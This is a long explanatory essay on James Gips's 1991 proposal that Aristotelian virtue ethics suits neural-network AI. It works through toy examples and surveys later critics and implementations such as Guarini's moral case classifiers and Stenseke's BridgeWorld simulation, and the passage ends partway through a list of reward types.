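# James Gips on virtue ethics and neural networks as a route to ethical robots

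## What did Gips say about virtue and neural networks?

In a short 1991 paper, the computer scientist James Gips made one brief remark about character, that Aristotle's ethics, in which people become good by practice, fits well with the kind of AI that learns by training. The paper went through the options for what an ethical machine should follow: a list of rules, a calculation of good and bad results, or something closer to what people call good character. Anyone who wants to build such a machine must first choose among them. This work belongs to machine ethics, the branch of AI research that tries to build moral judgement into machines. In their edited collection *Machine Ethics* (2011), Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson describe the field's aim as giving machines ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving the dilemmas they might meet, and distinguish it from the study of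 how people ought to use machines.

Gips taught at Boston College from 1976 until he died in June 2018, at 72. With George Stiny he invented shape grammars, sets of rules that generate geometric designs. He later worked on computer access for people with severe disabilities. Boston College credits him with EagleEyes, which lets a person move a mouse pointer with their eyes, and Camera Mouse, which uses a webcam to let them move it with their head.

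Gips's *Towards the Ethical Robot* began as a talk at a May 1991 workshop in Perdido Key, Florida, on "android epistemology" (roughly, what a robot could know and how it could know it). An expanded version appeared in 1995 in the MIT Press volume *Android Epistemology*, and the Andersons reprinted the paper in their Cambridge collection in 2011. The reprint differs from Gips's manuscript in small ways; the robots in the opening line, for instance, became "free-ranging critters". Gips had little earlier work to survey. Another paper at the workshop, by Jack Adams-Webber and Ken Ford, described the first actual computer system for ethics that he had heard of.

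Gips starts by asking what the top-level instructions should be for mobile robots that roam freely. The best-known answer is the Three Laws of Robotics, from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the other laws. Gips sets aside the difficulty of programming these laws and objects to the laws themselves. He calls them "laws for slaves" and wants robots that behave "more like equals, more like ethical people".

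Gips's robot has to meet a much higher standard than an obedient one, because it must make moral judgements that an obedient robot can mostly leave to whoever gives the orders. So he looks through what philosophers have said about how people should behave for something he could implement in a program.

### Adding up the consequences

A consequentialist theory judges an action by the goodness of the situation it brings about. A robot that reasoned this way would need four things, by Gips's count: a way of describing the situation in the world, a way of generating possible actions, a means of predicting the situation each action would lead to, and a method of evaluating how good a situation is. He grants that prediction is extremely difficult. The ethics, though, sits entirely in the evaluation, which generally has this form:

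∑ wᵢ pᵢ

Here pᵢ measures the pleasure, happiness or other good that person i receives, and wᵢ is the importance the robot gives that person. The robot calculates the sum for each available action and picks the one with the highest total.

Most of the moral disagreement is then about how to set the w's. An ethical egoist gives himself 1 and everyone else 0, which, Gips remarks, "eases the calculations, but doesn't make for a pleasant fellow". An altruist gives himself 0 and everyone else a positive number. A universalist, the utilitarian ideal, counts everyone equally. Critics object that this can sacrifice a few people to the general happiness, and one reply is to give more weight to people who are worse off. Gips suspects that most people in practice favour those they know.

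Only in his discussion of rules does Gips mention a robot that makes a promise and then realises that keeping it might cause someone pain. This case is useful for illustrating all three kinds of theory. Suppose the robot has promised Anna that it will read her letter aloud at a family dinner, and then finds out that the letter will humiliate her brother Ben. As an illustration, keeping the promise could be worth +4 to Anna, −5 to Ben and 0 to the robot. Breaking it would then be worth 0 to Anna and Ben and −2 to the robot, because people will trust it less.

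| Who counts, and how much | Anna, Ben, robot | Total if kept | Total if broken | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | −2 | keeps the promise |
| Altruist | 1, 1, 0 | −1 | 0 | breaks it |
| Universalist | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | −2 | keeps it |
| Extra importance for Ben, as the worse off | 1, 2, 1 | −6 | −2 | breaks it |

The facts are the same in every row. The altruist and the universalist differ only in whether they count the robot's own loss, so the verdict can depend on who counts as a person. Gips raises that question almost in passing, asking about women, strangers, foreigners, people in terminal comas, fetuses, whales and, finally, robots.

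Gips's main objection to consequentialist theories is that nobody knows how to predict pleasure or well-being in a way that lets us add up different people's amounts, or even compare them. The table assumes we can, because it puts Anna's 4 and Ben's −5 on one scale, but no instrument could have produced either figure. Gips does say that these theories look the most "scientific" and, at first glance, the easiest to put into a robot.

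Gips also notes that strict utilitarianism applies to every choice. Before each restaurant dinner or trip to the cinema, a person should ask whether the money would do more good feeding starving children. Critics call this unrealistic for human beings, but Gips answers that a robot could manage it. He says a government or a rich philanthropist could build thousands of such moral saints and send them out to help people, though he wonders whether we would like the result.

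### Following the rules

A deontological theory judges an action by whether it keeps or breaks a duty or rule, regardless of the consequences. Gips's main example is the philosopher Bernard Gert's system of ten rules: don't kill, don't cause pain, don't disable, don't deprive of freedom, don't deprive of pleasure, don't deceive, keep your promise, don't cheat, obey the law, and do your duty.

Two of these rules conflict in the case of Anna's letter. "Keep your promise" requires the robot to read it and "Don't cause pain" forbids it, so a program that only checked actions against the list would find a violation either way. A common remedy, which Gips takes from W. D. Ross, is to treat the rules as prima facie duties, which hold other things being equal but which a stronger duty can override. This is a fair description of such a conflict, but the programmer still needs to know which duty is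 stronger in this case. Philosophers also dispute whether some conflicts can be resolved at all.

Gert says one may break a rule only when an impartial rational person could advocate publicly allowing the violation. Such a person probably wouldn't want it known that robots may break a promise whenever keeping it would embarrass somebody, since a robot's promise would then be worth very little. The answer might well change if the letter were likely to drive Ben to despair. Gips finds the test "reasonable but tough to implement". The difficulty is that somebody would have to program the impartial person's judgment, which the list of rules doesn't supply.

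Gips still rates deontological theories above consequentialism, writing that they "seem to offer more hope". He thinks Kant's categorical imperative, the command to act only on principles one could will as universal law, might be tough to build into a reasoning system, but he could imagine basing one on a system like Gert's. Readers who know Gips through citations of his remark on virtue can easily miss that he gave more definite encouragement to rules.

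### Being instead of doing

Gips says that ethical theories generally fall into two types, consequentialist and deontological, and then adds a third, virtue ethics, which starts from good character (courage, justice, honesty) instead of from rules or outcomes. The question in virtue ethics is "What shall I be?" rather than "What shall I do?" Gips traces the approach to Plato and Aristotle and observes that Western ethics has emphasized duty since Kant.

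This is an uncomfortable change of subject for a programmer. Near the start of the paper, Gips repeats the saying that people have only one question, "What do I do now?", which they answer over and over. Virtue ethics answers it indirectly. The Greeks thought that right actions would follow from being wise, courageous, temperate and just, the four cardinal virtues of Plato's time. Aquinas had seven virtues, including faith, hope and love, and Schopenhauer had two, benevolence and justice. Gips reports these lists without choosing one.

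Gips is most interested in how a person acquires a virtue. Aristotle held that people can learn intellectual virtues by direct teaching, but that moral virtues come from practice and habit, which translators call habituation. In the passage Gips quotes from the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that "it is by doing just acts that we become just" and that lawmakers make citizens good by training them in good habits. Gips comments that practice is important "rather than theory".

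Gips also warns that in modern times people often turn virtue-based systems back into rules for action, asking someone to *act* wisely and justly, when the older idea was to *be* wise and just. If Schopenhauer's two virtues were written into the robot as commands in the case of Anna's letter, "act justly" would require it to read the letter, because it gave its word, and "act benevolently" would require it to spare Ben. The two rules would conflict, as Gert's ten did.

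On Aristotle's view, a robot that had the two virtues would have experience with many promises and many hurt feelings, and it would see what this dinner called for. Perhaps it would take Anna aside beforehand and ask her to release it from the promise, an option missing from the table above because nobody thought to include it. Aristotle called this ability to see what a situation calls for, and why, practical wisdom, which Gips does not discuss. The theory also gives programmers no method for producing such a robot or for checking whether it has the virtues.

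### Four sentences on connectionism

Gips then turns to a different kind of AI. Researchers in 1991 had two broad approaches to choose from. The established one was symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote knowledge down as explicit statements and rules. Its best-known product was the expert system. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" might interview a doctor and turn the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, which the program chained together to reach a diagnosis.

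Connectionism, which had come back into fashion in the 1980s, uses networks of simple connected units. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by the strength of the connection that carried it, adds up the results and passes a signal on. Those strengths are the network's weights, and nobody writes them in by hand. In the commonest method, the trainer shows the network an example, compares its output with the correct one, and has the program nudge each weight so as to shrink the error, thousands of times over. (The w's in the consequentialist sum are another matter, although the arithmetic looks alike. A moral theorist picks each of them for a reason, and each belongs to one person. A single weight in a trained network usually stands for nothing that anyone could name.)

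Connectionism was a theory of the mind as well as an engineering method. Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, defines it in *Artificial virtuous agents* (2021) as the view that artificial neural networks can explain mental phenomena. Stenseke dates its true rise to this century, when fast chips were combined with the large amounts of training data of the internet age. The networks Gips wrote about were tiny by comparison.

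In a four-sentence paragraph, Gips wrote that the virtue-based approach, especially Aristotle's, "seems to resonate well with the modern connectionist approach to AI". He said that both seem to stress "the immediate, the perceptual, the non-symbolic", and that both emphasise development by training rather than the teaching of abstract theory. He referred readers to the philosopher Paul Churchland, who had written about moral knowledge from a connectionist point of view.

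Gips claims two likenesses, one in what a moral agent responds to and one in how it learns. He hedges the first with "seem" and states the second without qualification. He does not claim that a network could become virtuous, or that connectionism is the best route to an ethical robot. He listed the parts a robot would need for consequentialism, but he gives no such list here, nor any algorithm, training data or experiment, and he never settles which virtues the robot should have. Training it on cases like Anna's letter would require a stock of situations and someone to say what the right response to each one was, and Gips discusses neither. This is also the only one of the three approaches for which he names no obstacle to implementation, most likely because he had not developed it far enough to find one. He calls the whole paper "speculative" and says he means it to raise questions.

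A page or two later, Gips makes another suggestion, which relies on symbolic AI rather than neural networks. He suggests that philosophers may be the wrong people to ask about ethics, and asks whether a knowledge engineer should follow Mother Teresa around, ask her why she decides as she does, and try to put her reasoning into "an expert ethical system". Learning from a moral exemplar, a person whose conduct others copy in order to become good, belongs to the virtue tradition, but the method is symbolic AI. It depends on Mother Teresa being able to explain why she acts, and on her reasons still holding when translated into rules. A connectionist would train a network on what she did and might never ask her anything. Gips does not remark on the contrast.

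The Mother Teresa project suits the paper's stated purpose better. Gips quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who held that people do not really understand something until they can teach it to a computer, that is, express it as an algorithm. Gips hopes that building ethical systems will reveal the assumptions hidden in ethical theories and teach people to behave better. He also thinks a robot might serve best as an adviser, telling people which action would be best and why. Written rules can supply those reasons, but a trained network may behave well without showing its makers why. Gips does not mention this drawback, though Stenseke lists such opacity among the critical unsolved problems for his own design of a virtuous machine.

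### Whether the robot earns its halo

Gips asks whether a robot successfully trained to behave ethically would actually be ethical. He compares this to John Searle's Chinese room, the thought experiment about whether a computer that can converse in Chinese really understands it. Searle's puzzle leads to the old problem of how anyone knows that other people have minds, when all one can observe is their behaviour. Gips thinks the ethical version leads to the question of free will. Perhaps a creature must make a conscious choice of its own volition before anyone can call it ethical. But he also asks whether human free will differs in any essential way from a robot's. A drawing near the front of the paper shows the ethical robot "before" and "after", and Gips asks, without answering, whether the robot could earn its halo.

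The question is harder for virtue ethics than for the other two theories, though Gips does not say so. A consequentialist can be satisfied if the robot brings about good results, and a deontologist, at least of the simpler sort, if it follows the rules. But a virtue ethicist, who asks "What shall I be?", thinks ethics involves more than good behaviour.

Later writers have treated the paper generously. Anderson and Anderson, in their *Introduction* (2011) to the part of the collection that reprints it, call it "seminal" and open their overview with it. They credit Gips with proposing that the worse off be given extra importance, though he had put this forward more loosely, as one approach among several. Stenseke names Gips among several authors who have pointed out the appeal of combining virtue ethics with connectionism, and he uses Gips's verb, writing that one "resonates well" with the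 other. Gips's work is the earliest of the four he cites there, by more than a decade.

Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, goes further and lists Gips among those who proposed that connectionism could *realise* artificial virtue. This claims more than Gips's four sentences support. Stenseke also sketches the three moral theories as algorithms. The consequentialist one picks the action with the highest utility, and the deontological one looks up the rule that applies, but for virtue ethics he draws only a puzzle. He notes that hardly anyone had tried to build a virtue-ethics version.

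## Does moral habit really resemble the training of a neural network?

Gips likens virtue to neural networks in two ways, saying that both are perceptual and non-symbolic and that both develop by training. These claims need separate tests because either could hold without the other. Most children learn their multiplication tables by drill, although the tables are entirely symbolic, while a newborn baby flinches at a loud noise with no training and no symbols. The claim about training is easier to examine because a very small network is enough to show how training works.

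### One unit learns to help

In the simplest case, Stenseke suggests, a virtue could be a perceptron, a single unit that adds up its weighted inputs and gives one of two outputs, depending on whether the total is above zero. Suppose a robot has one of these for courage. Its two inputs are how much danger someone else is in and how much risk the robot would run by helping, and the weights start at 0.2 and −0.5. When the danger is 1 and the risk is 1, the sum is

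(0.2 × 1) + (−0.5 × 1) = −0.3

This is below zero, so the robot does not help, but the trainer thinks it should have. The usual correction adds a small amount, here 0.2, to each weight for every unit of its input, so the weights become 0.4 and −0.3. In the same situation, the result is now 0.1, so the robot helps.

Nobody has told the robot what to do when the risk is 2. The sum is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it still holds back. Correcting the robot on one case has changed the sums for cases it has never met. This makes the comparison with habit attractive, since a person who has acquired a habit of courage is also ready for emergencies they never rehearsed.

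Suppose the trainer then decides that holding back at a risk of 2 was cowardly, and corrects the robot again. The danger weight rises by 0.2 and the risk weight by 0.4, which makes the risk weight positive. The robot will now rush into a burning building with nobody inside. The trainer has to make a third correction, on the empty building, to stop it.

| | Danger weight | Risk weight | Danger 1, risk 1 | Danger 1, risk 2 | Danger 0, risk 1 |
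|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3, holds back | −0.8, holds back | −0.5, holds back |
| First correction | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1, helps | −0.2, holds back | −0.3, holds back |
| Second correction | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7, helps | 0.8, helps | 0.1, rushes in |
| Third correction | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5, helps | 0.4, helps | −0.1, holds back |

Aristotle described courage as a mean between cowardice and rashness, and Stenseke notes that this resembles a neural network unit that has to settle between two extremes. Moral habit and network training can also both overshoot, as when a timid child who is encouraged to be brave becomes rash.

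The network's weights, however, contain no reason why helping is good. If the trainer had marked every rescue as a mistake, the same arithmetic would have produced a network that reliably avoided rescuing anyone. Human habituation works this way too. Aristotle observed that people become good builders by building well and bad builders by building badly. Moral habit and network training are alike in this respect, since both pass on whatever morals the teacher has.

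### Knowing a theft when you see one

Gips recommended Paul Churchland's "Moral Facts and Moral Knowledge", the last chapter of the 1989 book *A Neurocomputational Perspective*. Churchland, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, later took a bolder position than Gips's. He holds that moral learning *is* the training of a network, because the brain is a network and experience gradually adjusts the strength of its connections. Churchland (1998) describes moral knowledge as a set of skills for recognising what is going on between people and for acting well in response.

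His model is face recognition. He describes an artificial network that learns from photographs to tell faces from other things, then male faces from female ones, and then a handful of named people. No connection in it contains a definition of a face. Training divides up the possible patterns of activity in the network's middle layer, so that similar faces produce similar patterns and each named person has a region of their own. Churchland suggests that the brain sorts conduct in the same manner, first into what matters morally and what doesn't, then into bad and praiseworthy, and then into lying, cheating, stealing and so on. At the centre of each region is a prototype, a typical case to which the brain compares new ones. He labels his diagram of this moral space "conjectural", which is fair, since the evidence he gives for its structure is an analogy with faces. (Marcello Guarini later trained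 a small network on moral cases.)

In *Rules* (2015), Churchland imagines a schoolchild who sees Johnny sneaking a banana out of the lunch bag next to Michael. The child sees a theft and tells Johnny off within a second, without consulting any rule. But the child may be wrong, because Michael may have stolen the banana from Johnny earlier. When the child learns this, the scene suddenly looks different, and Churchland takes this to be the brain moving from one prototype to another.

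Churchland argues that moral behaviour cannot depend on following stated rules, and he gives several examples. Chimpanzees and wolves keep a social order without any language in which to state rules. A basketball player could memorise 10,000 rules and still have no time to find the right one during play. A congressman who defended the public display of the Ten Commandments on television could name only three of them, but Churchland supposes that he was a decent man. Churchland's Aunt Betty lost all use of language after a stroke, but she could still comfort a tearful child and divide the pastries fairly.

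Aunt Betty is good evidence that a person can exercise moral skill without words, but much weaker evidence about how people acquire it, because she had decades of being told things before her stroke. The congressman example shows that people don't consult a memorised list of rules, but few philosophers who believe in moral rules thought they did.

Churchland calls Aristotle the "original champion" of this picture of moral knowledge, and two other philosophers developed the connection. David DeMoss argued in 1998 that a connectionist account of the brain can explain how a person might be morally excellent in Aristotle's sense. Casebeer (2001), in *Natural Ethical Facts*, combined connectionism with an Aristotelian ethics based on biology, in which moral claims are claims about how human beings function well. Moral knowledge, on this account, is mostly know-how, and Casebeer argued that networks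 are the best available explanation of how a brain could hold it. His support is not fully independent of Churchland, who chaired the committee for this work, a doctoral dissertation.

Aristotle would have accepted much of the comparison between moral habit and neural network training, and Gips was right about the part that concerns perception. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* describes Aristotle's virtuous person as one who "sees truly and judges rightly". Aristotle also thought that young people lack practical wisdom because it deals with particular cases, which become familiar only through experience.

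"Non-symbolic" is harder to defend, given Churchland's own account of disagreement. He says a situation is morally ambiguous when it activates two prototypes that call for incompatible actions. Anna's letter, for instance, is both a promise to keep and a cruelty to avoid. When people disagree about such a case, Churchland says, they point out how it resembles others on which they already agree, and seldom deduce anything from rules. In the abortion debate, one side calls an early fetus a clutch of cells and the other calls it a tiny person. This describes many moral arguments well, but people who argue this way are using words to give each other reasons, so symbols are part of moral thought even as he describes it.

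### What Aristotle wanted besides habit

In Book II, chapter 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks how people can become just by doing just acts, when doing just acts seems to require being just already. He answers that a beginner can do what a just person does without doing it *as* a just person does, much as someone can produce a grammatical sentence by luck or with prompting. To act virtuously, people must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and settled character. He contrasts this with crafts, where it is enough that the product turns out well.

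A trained network comes closest to meeting the requirement of a settled character. Once training stops, the courage unit's weights stay at 0.6 and −0.1, and it will respond to the same emergency the same way every time. Whether it has knowledge is more doubtful, because the unit receives a 1 and only the trainer knows that the 1 means a drowning man. The unit cannot choose the rescue for its own sake, because it has nothing that could count as a choice.

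Aristotle expected practice to supply this, and the classicist Myles Burnyeat gave an influential explanation of how it could in *Aristotle on Learning to be Good* (1980). On his reading, someone can be told that an action is noble, and believe it, without having really learned it. They learn it only when they come to love such actions for their nobility and so enjoy doing them. A boy who shares his sweets because his mother is watching is practising, and when he starts to like sharing, he has learned something she could not have taught him just by telling him.

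Burnyeat also says that people first learn what is noble and just by doing noble and just things, not by induction from a series of instances. This is awkward for Gips, because induction from a series of instances is roughly how the most common kind of network learns. Reinforcement learning, in which a program acts and receives a reward, is closer to what Burnyeat describes, and Stenseke prefers it for artificial virtue partly because the program learns by acting. But a reward is only a number that training increases. If the reward were praise from others, as Stenseke proposes in one case, the robot would be in roughly the same position as the boy while his mother is watching.

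Moral education continues after a person has learned to take pleasure in the right things. *The acquisition of virtue in Aristotle*, a paper that applies Burnyeat's reading to rehabilitation and the death penalty, sets out his distinction between "the that" and "the because". A well-brought-up person first knows *that* an action is right, and can later learn why. Scholars disagree about how much of the second stage is already present in the first. Some believe that habituation trains the learner's reason from the start, while others think it is wholly non-rational and leaves people with a desire for honour and a fear of shame. The comparison with neural networks is much more convincing if habituation is non-rational.

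On either reading, Aristotle thought a person must eventually understand the reasons for acting well. In Book VI he makes practical wisdom an intellectual virtue that a person needs to be fully good. It includes perceiving the particulars of a situation and deliberating when the right action isn't obvious. The robot that takes Anna aside before dinner and asks her to release it from its promise has to see that the evening is about to go wrong. It also has to work out that Anna can release it because it made the promise to her, which is reasoning that anyone could put into a sentence. Gips's first likeness is therefore only half right, because virtue involves symbolic reasoning as well as perception.

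### As good as a nice teenager

Groff and Symons accept much of the comparison in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine trained on many praiseworthy decisions could respond well to new situations, because habits are regular and machine learning is good at learning regularities. They call this "nice teenager level" morality, after the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse's remark about what morally mature adults have that nice adolescents lack.

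The teenager lacks practical wisdom, and Groff and Symons argue that no training could supply it. A trained system acts on patterns of the form "in circumstances x, do y, with some probability". Wise people also know when to depart from the pattern, and what to do then. Groff and Symons describe someone who has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, but then gets the chance to fulfil a lifelong wish to see the band Primus, which would mean a night away. At least some adults would forgive the broken promise. An adolescent might insist that a promise is a promise, and Groff and Symons expect a machine to be just as unable to rank the two considerations. This forecast about behaviour now looks wrong, because today's language models readily discuss whether the concert might outweigh the promise.

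Their more serious argument is about where such a ranking could come from. Suppose a hospital trains one system on examples of respect for patients and also on examples of fairness in sharing out resources. When the two conflict, the system needs a way to rank them. A third set of training examples might provide a ranking, but that set could conflict with something else and would need to be ranked in turn.

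The regress is less of a problem than it looks. The courage unit weighs danger against risk in a single sum, without a third unit to decide between them, and a larger network could learn to weigh respect against fairness from cases that involve both. Stenseke's cruder remedy is to let the virtue with the larger weight win, but that would settle Anna's letter the same way at every dinner, which is the rigidity Groff and Symons complain of. His better suggestion is to train the part of the network that decides which virtue a situation calls for. Groff and Symons could still answer that the wisdom then belongs to whoever chose the training cases. That seems right, but the same is true of children, at least at first.

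Stenseke also replies to the argument that no machine can be virtuous because machines follow rules and virtuous people don't. Each unit in a network does follow a rule, as the courage unit does. But a neuron does something similar, either firing or not, and roughly 86 billion of them make up a brain whose thinking is not rule-following in that narrow sense. This is a good answer to that argument, but Groff and Symons's objection doesn't depend on machines following written rules. They say that even a flexible, statistical pattern is still a pattern, and that practical wisdom by definition is not one.

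Much therefore depends on how wisdom is defined. If wisdom cannot be a regularity, no amount of good judgement from a machine could count as evidence of it. The definition also makes it hard to call human beings wise if Churchland is right that a wise person's judgement consists of trained connections between neurons. Groff and Symons accept that anyone who believes in practical wisdom must also believe in powers, which are real capacities of things that do not reduce to regular sequences of events. They give readers who are unwilling to adopt this metaphysics little reason to think that machines cannot develop beyond the level of a teenager.

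### Whether a virtue needs a body

The teenager comparison may also be too generous. Hursthouse's nice adolescents want to do the right thing, while Groff and Symons themselves say that a machine would have no emotions, which Aristotle considered essential to good character. They have granted the machine only behaviour that matches good habits, and Aristotle would not have called that a virtue of any grade.

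Sharkey (2017), a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, makes this point without relying on Aristotle in *Can we program or train robots to be good?* Sharkey draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who argues that morality in mammals grew out of the brain chemistry of attachment, as they came to feel pain and fear on behalf of their young and then more widely, not just for themselves. Sharkey argues that a robot cannot feel pain or care even about itself, let alone others, because it has no living body. It is hard to see how a robot without guilt or regret could reflect on what it has done and build a morality of its own.

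Paul Churchland's own evidence supports her view. He describes a patient, EVR, a respected accountant with an IQ of 140 who had a brain tumour removed. The operation left his IQ unchanged but cut off his practical reasoning from the emotional reactions that normally accompany it. Within six months he had lost his job and made a series of damaging financial decisions, and his wife divorced him. Even Mendieta and Wagner (2024), who want to build Aristotelian robots, hold in *The Aristotelian Robot* that morality involves emotion before it engages reason.

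EVR's case is not decisive, though. It shows what happens when a brain that evolved to use feelings loses access to them, but a machine built without feelings might manage by other means. Sharkey also relied on how narrow the ethical robots of 2017 were, citing one that could only stop other robots from falling into a hole. That part of her argument has dated. Her point about bodies has not, because better performance does not give a machine anything to feel. She concluded that we should keep robots out of roles that call for moral understanding, such as minding children or deciding whom to kill in battle.

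Stenseke replies by giving up on reproducing human virtue and aiming instead for machines that perform its function in a particular role. A robot lifeguard that reliably pulls people out of the sea is courageous in this sense, whatever it does or doesn't feel. He also thinks that giving machines humanlike consciousness might be wrong, since they could then suffer. Okamoto (2023), in *Clockwork Courage*, defends a similar idea under the name "virtual virtues". Human virtues help the people who have them to flourish, but a robot's would serve the well-being of the people its actions affect. Okamoto can therefore answer critics who say that an excellent robot is no more ethical than an excellent hammer, because the standard of excellence for such a robot is how well it treats people.

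The swimmer will probably side with Stenseke. But his version is far from Aristotle's. He uses "practical wisdom" to mean, broadly, whatever an agent learns from experience. He adds in a note that his agents do not "know" things in the ordinary sense, so what they have is closer to *techne*, the know-how of a craft. Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from craft, and said we could judge craft by its products alone.

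Gips's second comparison, about training, holds up better against these objections than his first. Neither Groff and Symons nor Sharkey gives any reason to doubt that repeated correction can build a stable tendency that carries over to new cases, or that bad examples will build a bad one. But for Aristotle, this was only the start of a moral education. The learner also had to come to enjoy good actions and understand the reasons for them, and nothing in the training of the courage unit corresponds to either.

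## What happened when researchers tried to build virtuous machines?

For almost three decades after Gips's talk, researchers recommended virtue for machines far more often than they tried to build it. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen developed the idea more fully in their book *Moral Machines*. Their chapter *Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* (2009) presents virtue as a hybrid of two ways of giving a machine morals. In a top-down approach, programmers state general principles and the machine applies them to cases. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from cases. Virtue combines the two because people can describe honesty or courage explicitly, but a machine would apparently have to learn them. Gips had emphasized almost only training, so Wallach and Allen added a role for explicit description that his remark had left out.

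Few programmers followed them. Stenseke's remark that hardly anyone had tried is based on *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey in which Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues set out to collect and classify every paper describing a machine-ethics implementation. Most technical work relied on duties, consequences or both.

In 2016 Thornton and colleagues borrowed one part of virtue ethics when they designed controls for a self-driving vehicle. The vehicle's role in society affected how strictly it followed traffic rules, so an ambulance with a dying passenger might run a red light. Stenseke calls this elegant but points out that the vehicle has no character traits and does not learn.

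### A network that judged Jack and Jill

Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Ontario, was meanwhile training networks to judge moral cases. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes an early one that learned from 22 cases about Jack and Jill. The right answer was "permissible" if Jack killed Jill and this saved innocent lives, but "impermissible" if he killed her and made a lot of money. Guarini then tested the network on 38 more cases, and Wallach calls it "relatively good" at classifying them. However, it could become biased for or against one sex unless Jack and Jill did exactly the same things in the training cases. It also couldn't give reasons for its verdicts.

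The larger network in Guarini's *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013), the Moral Case Classifier, still had only 57 units. Eight received the case description, 24 hidden units processed it, and one output the verdict, with a target of 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. The other 24, called context units, stored a copy of the hidden units' activity and fed it back to them. They served as working memory, because the network received each case one phrase at a time, first "Jill", then "kills". The phrases covered two people, two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences.

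Guarini tried two ways of training the network. In "straight training", the target stayed at zero until the network had received the whole case, and then changed to the verdict. In "subcase training", the network had to classify the case as each part came in. Subcase training was faster every time, and it worked on some networks that straight training could not train. This is probably because a single verdict at the end gives little indication of which phrase was responsible, and by then only traces of the early phrases remain in the context units. With a verdict partway through, the correction depends only on the few phrases received so far.

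Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Some of the cases came from an argument about abortion in which the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines that kidnappers have connected your kidneys to a famous violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. In the training cases, it was permissible to let someone die to escape an imposed burden like this one, but impermissible to kill someone for the same purpose. The test set had 33 cases of each kind, and the network gave the expected verdict on all 66. The test was fairly easy, though, because the new cases rearranged phrases it had been trained on.

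Guarini was more interested in what the network had learned. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who thinks that moral judgement needs no principles, had suggested that neural networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without them. The Moral Case Classifier looks like a good example because nobody gave it a moral rule, but when Guarini tested the parts of a case separately, killing seemed to count against an action and escaping a burden in its favour. The output for "Jack kills Jill" alone was "impermissible". When he replaced the verb with a meaningless blank, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and escaped a burden, the output was "permissible". Killing counted for more when the two occurred together.

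He calls such considerations contributory standards. Each normally counts for or against an act, but its weight can vary, and other considerations can outweigh it. This is close to the prima facie duties that Gips took from Ross. The hidden units supported the interpretation. By one statistical measure, a case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the final verdict was "impermissible". This makes sense if killing and escaping a burden counted separately and in opposite directions throughout, and the balance between them shifted between the hidden units and the output. Guarini accepts that other measures of distance might give different results.

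Gips's contrast between training and theory is therefore less sharp than it looks. The network contained no sentences about right and wrong, but an observer could describe much of its behaviour using considerations that anyone could write down. The network could not use such a description. Guarini gives the example of someone who knows that rape and slavery are wrong but has never heard of autonomy. On learning the concept, this person may suddenly see that both violate it. Guarini's classifier would need retraining on new descriptions of the old cases, which is too slow to explain a sudden insight.

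Guarini and Benko (2016) later compared two moral classifiers in *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence*, only one of which was sensitive to the order in which it received information. The order-sensitive network had an advantage in learning and handled noisy input better, although order sensitivity sounds like a defect, since the order in which the facts are given shouldn't change whether a killing was wrong.

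These networks only passed judgement, like someone reading about Jack and Jill in a newspaper, whereas Aristotle's learner becomes just by doing just acts.

### Courage, generosity and honesty in BridgeWorld

Howard and Muntean proposed in 2017 to develop machine virtues by a process like evolution. They would take a population of neural networks, select the ones that did best on moral problems, vary them and repeat, until networks with a small and efficient set of virtues emerged. Stenseke objects that the search would have infinitely many dimensions. He also thinks their standard of fitness was so unclear that good agents might never appear, even with unlimited computing power. Howard and Muntean's only results, which he calls fragmentary, came from networks that learned to spot anomalies in moral data.

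Stenseke's simulation was, as far as he knew, the first computational implementation of a moral agent based solely on virtue ethics. It takes place in BridgeWorld, where 100 agents live on a central island and food grows on only one of four outer islands at a time. Each day every agent crosses a bridge to look for food, with a one-in-ten chance of falling into the water, and then returns and eats. An agent that has no food left when it is time to eat starves.

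This creates three dilemmas. An agent that knows where the food is can tell another the truth or lie. An agent crossing a bridge that another has fallen from can attempt a rescue or walk on. An agent with food can share it with a beggar or refuse. An agent loses nothing by lying, while rescuing and sharing put it in danger or leave it with less food, so no agent has a selfish short-term reason to help, even though every agent may need help later.

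Each agent has three virtues, honesty, courage and generosity, and each virtue is a number between −1 and 1. An agent tells the truth if its honesty is above zero and shares if its generosity is above zero. Each time an agent falls into the stream, the program picks a random stream level between −1 (calm) and 1 (deadly), and the other agent attempts a rescue if its courage is higher than that level. If the rescue fails, both agents drown.

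These rules give BridgeWorld a literal golden mean. When the stream level is s, a rescue fails with probability (1 + s)/2 and costs two lives, so the average cost of an attempt is

2 × (1 + s)/2 = 1 + s lives

If an agent walks on, one agent dies, so attempting a rescue saves lives on average only when s is below zero. An agent with courage of 0 attempts only those rescues. If every agent had courage of 0 and somebody else was always on the bridge, there would be 0.75 deaths per fall. There would be one death per fall if every agent was cowardly, with courage of −1, and never helped, or reckless, with courage of 1, and always jumped in.

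The agents start with random virtues and learn from a reward, which Stenseke calls eudaimonic, after Aristotle's word for flourishing. After each choice, the program strengthens or weakens the relevant virtue, depending on whether the choice raised the agent's reward. He compared three rewards:

- The selfish reward goes up when an agent ignores a drowning neighbour or a beggar, and down when it helps. It is neutral about lying.
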